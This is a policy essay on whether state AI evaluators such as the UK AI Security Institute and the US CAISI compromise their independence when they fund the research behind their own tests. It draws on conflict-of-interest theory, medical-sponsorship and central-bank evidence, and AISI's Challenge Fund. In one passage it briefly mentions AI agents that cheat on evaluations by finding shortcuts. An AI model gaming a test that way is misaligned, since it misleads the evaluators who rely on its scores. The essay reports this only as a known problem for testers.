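# Independence problems when a state evaluator also funds the research it relies on

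## How research money turns into official findings about AI models

A state evaluator is a government body that tests AI models and reports on their capabilities, risks or safeguards. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Both also do their own research, and AISI funds outside researchers as well. The results of this research can become tests later used on new models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Drug, food and environmental regulators have had versions of this arrangement for decades, but in AI it is only a few years old.

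The concern is whether an evaluator can judge fairly when it uses methods in which it has invested its own money, staff or reputation. This is hard to assess as a whole because funding leads to a finding in several steps: somebody sets a research agenda, somebody awards the funds, researchers develop a method, an evaluator uses the method on a model, and somebody acts on the result.

### The five steps

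A government that fears AI models could help people with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen can test this with an uplift study. Researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary internet access, set both groups the same laboratory tasks, and measure the difference in their performance, which is called the uplift.

Before any research is funded, someone has to decide which risks deserve the money. AISI publishes its own priority areas. In the US, politicians choose more of the priorities. CAISI's official task list, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), directs it towards "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Legislators also add items one at a time. The House Science Committee's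 *Full Committee Markup* records that in June 2026 members amended a bill on the centre to add standards for AI agents, research on interpretability (how a model works inside) and assessment of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The member who proposed the interpretability research also proposed child safety assessments, but withdrew that amendment. Mistakes at this step are hard to spot later, because a risk left off the list is not tested or mentioned in any official finding, and readers may take its absence as reassurance.

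The agency then chooses whom to fund. It can award an investigator-initiated grant, where the researchers designed the project and won a competition judged by experts, or it can commission research, where the agency specifies the question and often the method. It can also assign the work to its own staff. The risk is that the agency funds people who already share its assumptions, or that applicants trim their projects to fit those assumptions. Grants can also resemble commissions. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund in which AISI staff help shortlisted applicants refine their proposals before the institute decides on them.

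Most of the technical choices come at the third step, and researchers make them. In the uplift study they decide how many novices to recruit, how long to give them, what counts as success and how much coaching the novices get in using the model. Each choice affects the measured uplift. For example, if the tasks are so easy that both groups succeed, or so hard that both fail, the uplift looks like zero. Validation means showing that a test measures what it is said to measure, reliably enough for its use, and for uplift studies even the ground rules are still in draft. On 24 November 2026 CAISI put out NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comments that runs until 22 February 2027. AI developers can also have a say in methods. They know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient test. The June draft of the U.S.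 House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require CAISI to consult them before it published any standard, guideline or best practice.

Staff who evaluate a model choose which test to run, on which version of the model and with how much effort. They may also trust a test more than it deserves because their own agency paid for it. In Britain and the US, they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. CAISI gets that cooperation through voluntary agreements, and a company that can walk away has some leverage over how the testing goes, even if it never uses it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that older agreements with OpenAI and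 Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms.

Last, someone acts on the result, or doesn't. The developer may fix a weakness, a minister may restrict a model, a regulator may impose a fine, and the evaluator may publish or keep quiet. A sound finding can still go wrong here, for instance if "this study detected no uplift" turns into "the model is safe" in a minister's speech. It can also go unused. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before the model concerned went offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests had little influence on a decision that came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. (Transformer covers AI policy; its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also pays for AI safety work.)

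Careful work at later steps doesn't remove errors made at earlier ones. If the researchers at step three set tasks that no novice could finish, a tester at step four can report the uplift study's findings honestly and still mislead readers. Asking whether the testers are honest is therefore not enough.

### Who performs which steps in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) covers the first four steps. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists its core activities as including evaluation before and after release, developing benchmarks and publishing methods. AISI funds outside work through grants and through the Alignment Project, to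 which AI companies also contribute. It has no direct regulatory powers, but it does have influence. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

CAISI does similar testing with far less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about it use the older initials. The name changed because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre's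 tasks are to develop guidelines, make voluntary agreements with companies, lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assess foreign models for hidden flaws or influence. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is an odd duty for a body that measures risk. Its tasks include collaborative research but no grant programme, so the awarding of grants matters less here than at AISI.

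Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to the wording reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. This set a maximum but guaranteed no minimum. Transformer put CAISI's money for the year at about $15 million, because it added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and put the budget of Britain's AISI at almost six times that. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), left the loan out and put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both ratios imply nearly the same British budget, between $80 million and $90 million a year.

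CAISI's position inside the government is less secure than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days. The successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Since June, NIST has posted an assessment of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, an item on its successor GLM-5.3, and new guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, so the AP overstated when it reported that the centre no longer publishes its research. Outsiders know less about the rules for testing American models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains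 hidden*.

No statute sets out CAISI's present duties. The House bill, H.R. 9363, would define its duties in law, and the committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to 0. The June draft would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which permits spending but does not provide the money. It would also create a programme of measurement research, so one body would handle more of the steps from funding to findings. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The draft gives the centre no power to regulate, and it bars any government from using what a company shares to regulate the company's related activities. The section that creates the centre would expire after five years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed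 an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In July Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a national framework for advanced AI.

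The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that enforces binding rules. It belongs to the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce those rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office contracts out much of the technical work. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The results of this commissioned research may inform decisions that can lead to large fines.

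Canada splits up the chain from funding to findings more than the others do. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute inside the federal industry department in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. One stream of the institute's research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation outside the government that runs competitions for projects that researchers propose. The other goes through the National Research Council, a public laboratory body, and follows the government's priorities. The institute has no regulatory powers, and Canada has no AI statute for it to enforce because the bill that would have created one died in Parliament in January 2025.

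| Body | Where it sits | Money | Research it pays for | Tests models? | Binding powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Government department | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Grants and in-house work | Yes | No |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, Commerce Department | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | In-house and joint work | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | About €9 million in one 2025 tender | Contracts | Yes, itself or through experts | Yes |
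| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Some, jointly with other institutes | No |

### Why an evaluator pays for research at all

State evaluators cannot buy a finished tool for measuring whether a model would deceive its users or help with an attack, and the people who run such tests say so. In December 2025 CAISI met its counterparts from an international network of state evaluators, in part to identify open questions in automated testing. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, in which case a high score may mean only that the agent found a shortcut. Obernolte asked for five times the amount in the bill but conceded that nobody could yet say how much money CAISI needs.

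Governments also face the problem that AI companies build the models, employ most of the people who understand them and own the computers. AISI advertises that its senior staff include alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A state evaluator with no research of its own would have to borrow tests from the companies it examines. That dependence would probably be worse than relying on tests it had paid for itself.

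The claim that general science funders won't pay for what evaluators need has some merit, but it is the weakest of the usual reasons. Academic careers reward new ideas more than rechecking a test on each new model, some tests lose their value once they are public, and frontier models change faster than most grant competitions run. AISI asks applicants to show that their research would not happen without its money, but setting that condition does not prove that other funding is lacking. General funders could also move into the area if legislators told them to. At the same June meeting, the House committee backed a national computing resource for AI researchers and amended a bill on the National Science Foundation's AI training programmes to support independent testing.

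Advocates tend not to separate these reasons. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (2026) urged Congress to raise spending at NIST and CAISI, arguing that federal oversight of AI needs sound test methods first. The signatories include Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley and the research organisation FAR.AI, which might hope to receive some of this research money. Their argument for public funding still holds, but it does not show that the evaluator should distribute the money, and Canada's use of CIFAR suggests that it need not.

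The advantage of having one body both fund research and evaluate models is that the people who run the tests know which ones are broken and can pay for repairs within months. But the same people must later judge whether the repairs worked. The question is when combining the two jobs makes an evaluator's findings less trustworthy, and at which of the five steps the damage happens.

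## When public research funding creates a conflict of interest

An agency can have a conflict of interest even if its staff are honest. The usual source for the definition is the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) describes a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest comes with the job. For a doctor it is the patient's health, and for a state evaluator it is an accurate account of what a model can do. Secondary interests include money, promotion and reputation. Most are harmless in themselves, and some are desirable, such as a scientist's interest in a good reputation.

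The US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's account in 2009. Its chapter, reproduced as the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. People with conflicts often answer that critics should look at their actual decisions instead, but most people who rely on a decision can't check it, and experts who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Motives are even harder to establish from outside.

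The legal scholar Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the term "conflict of interest" already had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. Thompson's vocabulary still suits state evaluators because it allows for interests other than money. Medical rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure, as the National Academies chapter acknowledges. But when a test that an agency funded works, the agency gains credit and perhaps more favorable treatment in the next budget, not a dividend. A rule that only required staff to declare their shareholdings would miss these interests.

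### Problems that resemble a conflict of interest

Bias is a systematic error in results or judgements, and it can occur without a conflict of interest. If scoring software marks some correct answers as wrong, every model looks weaker than it is, even though nobody benefits. A person with a large stake in a result can also report it accurately.

A university lab that needs AISI grants to keep operating is financially dependent on AISI and has a reason to please it. AISI does not depend on the lab in the same way, so its own independence problem as the funder must have a different cause.

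The independence problem is mostly one of self-review, which means judging work that one produced, paid for or approved earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, lists self-review separately from self-interest in its auditing standards. The standards, in GAO's *Independence*, illustrate self-review with auditors who report on a financial system they designed. But their examples of self-interest include an audit organisation that discovers a significant error in its own earlier work. Self-review can therefore become a conflict of interest when something goes wrong, because admitting the error can harm the reviewer.

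The analogy with auditors needs some care, because when AISI tests an OpenAI model, it is judging OpenAI's work. It judges its own work only when it decides whether the test is any good, but its finding about the model can't be more reliable than that decision.

Intellectual commitment can also bias a researcher, and removing the funding would not remove it. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI systems could escape human control may read an ambiguous result as confirmation. GAO's standards classify this as a "bias threat" and trace it to political, ideological, social or other convictions.

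The Institute of Medicine also distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two official duties require different actions. CAISI's duties to measure risks from AI and to resist regulation of American technology abroad can clash in this way. An official with both duties may have nothing personal to gain, so disclosure rules can't help much, but Congress could say which duty comes first.

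### Independent of whom?

An agency can be free of one influence and still be subject to another. A state evaluator might need independence from the companies, ministers, its own past choices, and the researchers it pays.

Evaluators' independence from the companies they test gets the most attention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of AI companies, including government ones, should be free from commercial or political influence. They say that payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. State evaluators don't rely on fees from the companies they test, but they do need those companies to give them access.

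AISI found out in September 2026 how little control it has over that access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). None of the reported reasons concerned AISI's findings about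 any model. An evaluator does have access at stake, but it could lose that access even if it softened its findings to protect it.

An evaluator's independence from ministers depends on who can appoint, dismiss and overrule its leaders. GAO's standards describe legal protections for government auditors, such as a bar on the audited entity abolishing its auditor and a duty to give the legislature reasons for removing the head of the audit body. These rules fit AI evaluators loosely because ministers are not the ones being tested, but ministers who want AI companies to invest still have an interest in the results. CAISI lacks such legal protections because it has no statute of its own.

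It is easier to protect an agency from outside pressure than from the influence of its own past choices. Even if Parliament gave AISI guaranteed funding and a board that ministers couldn't dismiss, its staff would still have reasons to defend tests they had paid for. Separating the grants team from the evaluators within AISI wouldn't satisfy GAO's standards either, because they treat units under common control as one organisation.

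The research community matters because an evaluator needs outsiders to criticise its methods. Few people have the skills, and if the evaluator funds many of them, its best critics are also its grant holders or hope to be. (US courts have had to consider whether a grant compromises a scientist who advises the agency that awarded it.)

Becoming more independent of the AI industry can make a state evaluator less independent in other ways. An evaluator that funds its own research no longer has to borrow the companies' tests, but it has more past choices to defend and more researchers who depend on it. A body that is independent of the industry may therefore still have a conflict of interest.

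### The argument and its premises

The case against combining the two jobs runs like this:

1. An agency gains or loses by how the research it funded turns out.
2. That stake can shift the agency's judgement.
3. Nothing outside the agency reliably corrects the shift.
4. So the agency's findings deserve less trust.

Critics who see a conflict of interest usually point to budgets. An institute that exists to find dangers in AI models has a harder time asking for money if it keeps finding none. Many of its staff also joined because they take the dangers seriously, so alarming results confirm that their work matters.

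Other interests favour reassuring findings. A government that wants AI investment would rather its own testers did not report that a new model is dangerous. Companies can also delay or limit testers' access to their models without refusing it. At CAISI, the balance of incentives probably depends on where the model was developed, since US officials would welcome an alarming finding about a Chinese model more than one about an American model.

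There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. Budget pressure comes once a year and mostly affects senior managers, while access is at stake every time a company has a new model. Readers also can't tell which pressure was stronger in a given case, so they don't know which way to correct for bias in a state evaluator's report, as they would if a company reported that its own model was safe.

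A more basic problem with resting the argument on budgets and access is that a state evaluator would want a larger budget and need the companies' cooperation even if it had never funded any research. Holding everything else fixed helps show what research funding adds.

### One study, three possible payers

Suppose a university team builds a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and tries it on a leading model. The funder could be the model's developer, a science council that funds all fields, or a state evaluator that intends to use the benchmark on later models. The researchers, tasks and model are the same in all three cases.

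The study could find that the model is dangerous, that it is safe, or that the benchmark doesn't work. The benchmark might fail, for example, because scores vary widely when someone rewords the instructions, or because they don't predict success against real networks.

| Payer | The model looks dangerous | The model looks safe | The benchmark doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faces delay and the cost of safeguards, but avoids a worse surprise if it learns early and in private | Can release the model and cite the study | Loses a study it might have cited, or gets rid of a test that embarrassed it |
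| Science council | Gets some credit for funding timely work | Gains little | Loses little, because it never planned to use the benchmark |
| State evaluator | Has a better case for its budget, but more friction with the developer and with ministers who want investment | Has easier relations with both, but a weaker case for its budget | Loses a tool it needs, and must correct any finding that relied on it |

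An evaluator that funded a benchmark has something to gain and something to lose whether the model looks safe or dangerous. If the benchmark fails, the evaluator mostly loses, and it loses more than it would from either result. Paying for the research therefore gives it a stake in the method being good. That stake doesn't consistently favor finding models safe or dangerous, because a broken benchmark can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

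The evaluator's stake also grows as it comes to rely on the benchmark. If the benchmark fails in a pilot study, the evaluator has lost a little money and has good reason to welcome the news, since it can fix the tasks before anyone relies on them. If the failure is discovered two years later, after the evaluator has used the benchmark on six models and a minister has quoted the results in Parliament, the evaluator has to withdraw published findings and has much more reason to explain the problem away.

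Funding research through a science council removes the evaluator's stake as funder, but the researchers still have a stake in the results. Council officials may not care how a study comes out, but the researchers do, because journals prefer striking results to a report that a benchmark failed. If the evaluator later adopts the benchmark and publishes findings with it, the evaluator also acquires a stake in the method.

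The agency therefore has a stake, but a narrower one than critics usually claim. Funding the research gives it a reason to think well of the method.

### The evidence that stakes shift judgement

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000. Lundh and colleagues pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, where 1 means that favourable outcomes were equally common in both groups.

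Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other sponsors to report that the treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. For favourable overall conclusions the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), although they rated that evidence as low quality. On harms they had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether results differed by sponsor.

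Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry studies and others in how they randomised patients, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment (1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the industry effect.

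Newer figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined prominent trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

None of this transfers directly to public funders. The Cochrane review put governments in the comparison group, together with every other sponsor that wasn't a company. It could not have detected a bias among government funders, because their studies were part of the standard against which it measured industry. A drug company also wants one particular answer about one particular product, and it may run the trial itself. A state evaluator that awards an investigator-initiated grant has less control than that, although commissioned research brings it closer. (Some contract researchers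 have told surveys that government clients press them too.)

Even when a company funds research, the effect on results depends on what the company stands to lose. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs. Studies without industry money found larger effects. One plausible reason is that a company loses a great deal by taking a weak drug into human trials, so it wants to find out at the animal stage if the drug is weak. The evaluator with a failed pilot study is in a similar position. The animal studies' written conclusions still favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry money, against 21 of 28 without, but that difference could be due to chance.

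The Cochrane review's warning about checklists does still apply to public funding. A study can pass the usual quality checks and still favour its sponsor, so an evaluator can't show that its funding did no harm just by citing good research design.

#### The claim that government money biases science

Wojick and Michaels (2015) made the accusation against public funders directly in *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They defined funding-induced bias as scientific activity in which the prospect of funding influences the result "in a way that benefits the funder". They listed fifteen practices where it might occur, from the programmes Congress pays for to exaggeration in the press, and suggested that a small early bias could grow at each later stage.

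This is useful as a list of places to look for bias, and the paper's distinction between research that tests a policy and research that assumes it applies well to AI. But the paper contains almost no evidence that the bias occurs. Wojick and Michaels say they make "no specific allegations". They measured how much research existed on each practice by counting Google Scholar hits, which shows at most that few people had studied the question. They took their examples from accusations that others, and Michaels himself, had made about climate science. They also suggested that specific allegations may be the strongest evidence of bias, but that standard would make any field with determined enemies count as biased.

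Their proposed measurements have a similar weakness. They suggest that heavy funding for one hypothesis and light funding for its rival might be evidence of bias, using the example of carbon dioxide against solar activity as the cause of climate change. But a funder with good judgement would also spend more on the better-supported hypothesis, and the evidence that humans are causing the warming is overwhelming. Similarly, if AISI gave few grants to researchers who think the risks of AI are exaggerated, the count alone wouldn't show whether AISI was biased or those researchers had sent weaker proposals.

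#### Central banks judging their own policy

A better test comes from economics. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing, and their own economists then studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the policy's effects in the US, Britain and the euro area. All the papers by central bankers reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of those by academics. The average estimate of the peak effect was 1.57 per cent of output. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were about 0.7 percentage points higher than in those written entirely by academics. The central bankers also described the policy in more favourable language.

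One possible explanation is career incentives. Authors whose estimates of the effect on output were one standard deviation larger later rose, on average, about half a step further up the career ladder, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38 per cent said that management always reviewed papers before release. Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked the policy, was an exception. Papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects than academics did, although that result is statistically weak.

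*Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2022) challenged the main finding. Martin Weale, who had sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, and Wieladek reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance, but the difference in tone remained. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied in a 2023 follow-up, also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that it made little sense to play down the extreme estimates, because they came from influential papers that central bankers had cited in speeches. They found a gap in the same direction from the lowest estimates to the highest, though it was mostly not statistically significant.

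Selection could also explain the gap. People who believe in government intervention may go to work for central banks, while sceptics may stay in universities. Fabo and colleagues had no direct evidence on this. They checked whether central bankers judged their own bank's programme more favourably than another's and found no sign of it, but few papers covered more than one programme. Selection could matter at AISI too, since it presumably attracts people who already worry about AI. If selection is the cause, separating the grants office from the testers would do little, and hiring some sceptics would help more.

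Research by central banks, which are public bodies, is closer to the case of a state evaluator than anything in the drug literature. Many central banks have strong legal protection from ministers, but this evidently doesn't make their economists neutral about central bank policy. The evidence suggests that public researchers can lean towards their employer's past decisions, though nobody has established by how much. An evaluation's summary deserves more suspicion than its tables, because the most robust difference is in tone.

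### Who would catch the error

A shift in judgement does less harm if someone else notices it. The companies are best placed to notice because they have the model and the staff, but they have a motive to look only when a finding hurts them. If a faulty test makes a model look dangerous, its developer will probably go through the method line by line, but if the fault makes the model look safe, the developer may never look, or may look and keep quiet. The mistakes that go uncorrected are therefore more likely to be ones that make models look safe, even if the evaluator's own staff lean towards alarm.

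Academics have no such motive, but they often lack access to the model before release and to tests that the evaluator keeps secret. Evaluators in other countries have better access, but two agencies can agree because their tests share a flaw. Events correct some findings, such as when a model that an evaluator called harmless is used in a serious attack, but by then the correction is too late to be of much use. If a government holds back a harmless model because of a false alarm, there may never be an event that reveals the mistake.

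Institutions are poorly placed to correct their own conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) explains that when a single researcher has a conflict, the institution usually has someone with nothing to gain who can review the case, but when the institution itself has the conflict, its senior officials may share the benefit. The book found no systematic research on institutional conflicts. It also defined them by the financial interests of institutions and their senior officials, so the definition would not cover an agency whose reputation depends on a benchmark.

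The claim that nothing outside the agency reliably corrects the shift is therefore close to true for reassuring findings, but too strong for alarming findings about a rich company's model.

### How much less trust

An agency's findings deserve less trust than the same findings would if the agency had no stake in the method. They may still deserve more trust than a developer's report on its own model, or than findings from an evaluator that has no conflicts because it knows nothing about the subject. An agency that funds research learns where its tests are weak. The Institute of Medicine accepts trade-offs of this sort but says they should be exceptional. In its example, a medical centre lets a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery help design an early trial, because safety may depend on the scientist's knowledge.

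The Institute's criteria for judging how serious a conflict is include how much discretion the person has, how far the consequences reach and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. State evaluators have wide discretion, which makes their conflicts more serious, because AI testing has few standard methods to limit improper influence. A bad finding by the EU AI Office can do the most damage because the Office can fine companies, but a fined company can go to court. AISI's findings carry no penalty, and nobody has a comparable right to challenge them.

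The loss of trust also depends on the type of finding, and the funder's stake in its method does the most damage to findings that a model is safe. Suppose AISI reports that it got past a model's safeguards and gives the developer the exact prompts it used. The developer can try them, and if they work, it doesn't matter who paid for the research behind them or how much AISI wanted to succeed. No single demonstration can confirm a report that novices gained no uplift from a model, so readers have to rely on the study's design.

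## Who chooses the research questions

The developer, science council and state evaluator in the cyberattack example all paid for the same study. In practice, whoever pays usually has a say in which study gets done. This influence over what researchers study, called agenda control, can skew a body of evidence even when every study in it is sound. Suppose an evaluator pays for twenty good studies of whether models can help people make weapons, and none of whether its own tests predict real attacks. Someone who reads all twenty may find nothing wrong with them and still be too confident in the evaluator's findings. Peer review can't fix this, because reviewers only see the studies that somebody proposed.

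### Undone science

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that civil society groups consider valuable but that nobody funds or completes. They argue that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, so knowledge tends to reflect the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They add that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves and some research needs no grant.

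One of the cases Frickel and colleagues describe concerns chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and a US–Canadian advisory commission argued that regulators should presume chlorinated industrial chemicals dangerous as a class. Regulators in both countries instead assessed chemicals one by one and restricted those that research had shown to be harmful. Government researchers therefore looked for individual harmful chemicals among many thousands. The critics replied that no agency had the money or the technical means to check them all. Frickel and colleagues call such a task "undoable science". Asking for more of this research helps maintain the system that the critics blamed for the problem, even though the request sounds prudent. Research into alternatives to chlorine was feasible but got much less attention.

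State evaluators also test AI models one at a time. A researcher who thought this testing could never keep up with new releases might want to study another form of oversight, but would find it awkward to ask a state evaluator to fund that work.

An agency can also control the research agenda through its choice of methods. Louisiana's air quality standards set limits on average concentrations over eight hours or a year, and regulators typically took a 24-hour sample every sixth day. People living near refineries wanted to record the spikes that follow an accident, so they used cheap devices called buckets, which sample the air for a few minutes. State officials rejected the residents' comparisons with the legal limits, reasonably, because a few minutes of bad air can't show that an annual average is too high. But the officials' reliance on averages also meant that hardly anyone studied whether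 the spikes made people ill. After residents of one town found high concentrations, Shell Chemical started its own monitoring there in 2002, which also measured long-term averages.

These are case studies, based on interviews and fieldwork, so they show how research goes undone but not how often. The concept also depends on who applies it, since one group may call research undone that another considers not worth doing. Activists can also stop research. Some of the 41 American scientists interviewed for another of the case studies avoided work on primates, or trials that teach alcoholics to drink moderately, because they feared campaigners. An unstudied question therefore does not by itself show that a funder did anything wrong.

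### Telling priorities from distortion

Every funder with a limited budget leaves some questions unanswered. It can legitimately choose by the severity of the risk, the chance that an answer would change a decision, and whether someone else is already funding the work, but it distorts the evidence if it avoids a question because of how the answer might affect the funder. Outsiders can seldom tell why a funder passed over a question, so they need something easier to check than its motives.

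One such check is whether a research question could get agency funding if its answer would embarrass the agency. The rules would have to allow the question, its reviewers would have to be people who don't answer to anyone it might embarrass, and the researcher would need the data and the freedom to publish. Failing to meet any one of these conditions is enough to keep the study from being done or read.

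The test has limits. A refusal to fund an embarrassing question proves little, because the question may be a bad one or belong to a different funder. Rules that allow such research also prove little until the agency has paid for some. It also matters who would be embarrassed, since an evaluator may readily fund research that embarrasses an AI company but avoid research that would embarrass a minister or the evaluator itself.

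### AISI's Challenge Fund

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply, and AISI asked for research within its remit, particularly in its priority areas. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. An AISI "Research Sponsor" then worked with each shortlisted applicant for about two weeks on the full proposal, and AISI aimed to decide within another four weeks. AISI pays the winners monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and meets them regularly to discuss progress.

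The institute also told applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing". That prospect reasonably appeals to researchers who want their work to matter. It also means that AISI staff can help shape a method, approve its funding and later rely on it in an evaluation.

Research Sponsors probably improve many proposals. They know which tests fail in practice, and a small university team may not. But an applicant who wants £200,000 is unlikely to tell the sponsor that AISI is asking the wrong question. The finished proposal won't show which ideas came from whom, either. AISI could make the sponsors' influence visible by publishing each winner's original expression of interest next to the final project. (The Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund with grants of up to £1 million, also offers AI Security Institute staff's help in shaping projects.)

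The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* welcomed proposals on topics in safe and secure AI outside the fund's remit. After three months and more than a hundred applications, the institute issued new priority areas, "now aligned more closely" with its in-house research agenda, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. This showed applicants more clearly what AISI wanted and probably made them less likely to propose anything else. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025.

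Outsiders had a much larger role in choosing projects under AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* says that two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice of 20. For the Challenge Fund, AISI's grants page and official notice describe the Research Sponsors but mention no outside reviewers.

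Research that could prove embarrassing might still fit the fund. A proposal to break through the safeguards on a company's model would fit well, and I would guess most applicants would conclude the same about a proposal to show that AISI's own cyber tests are unreliable.

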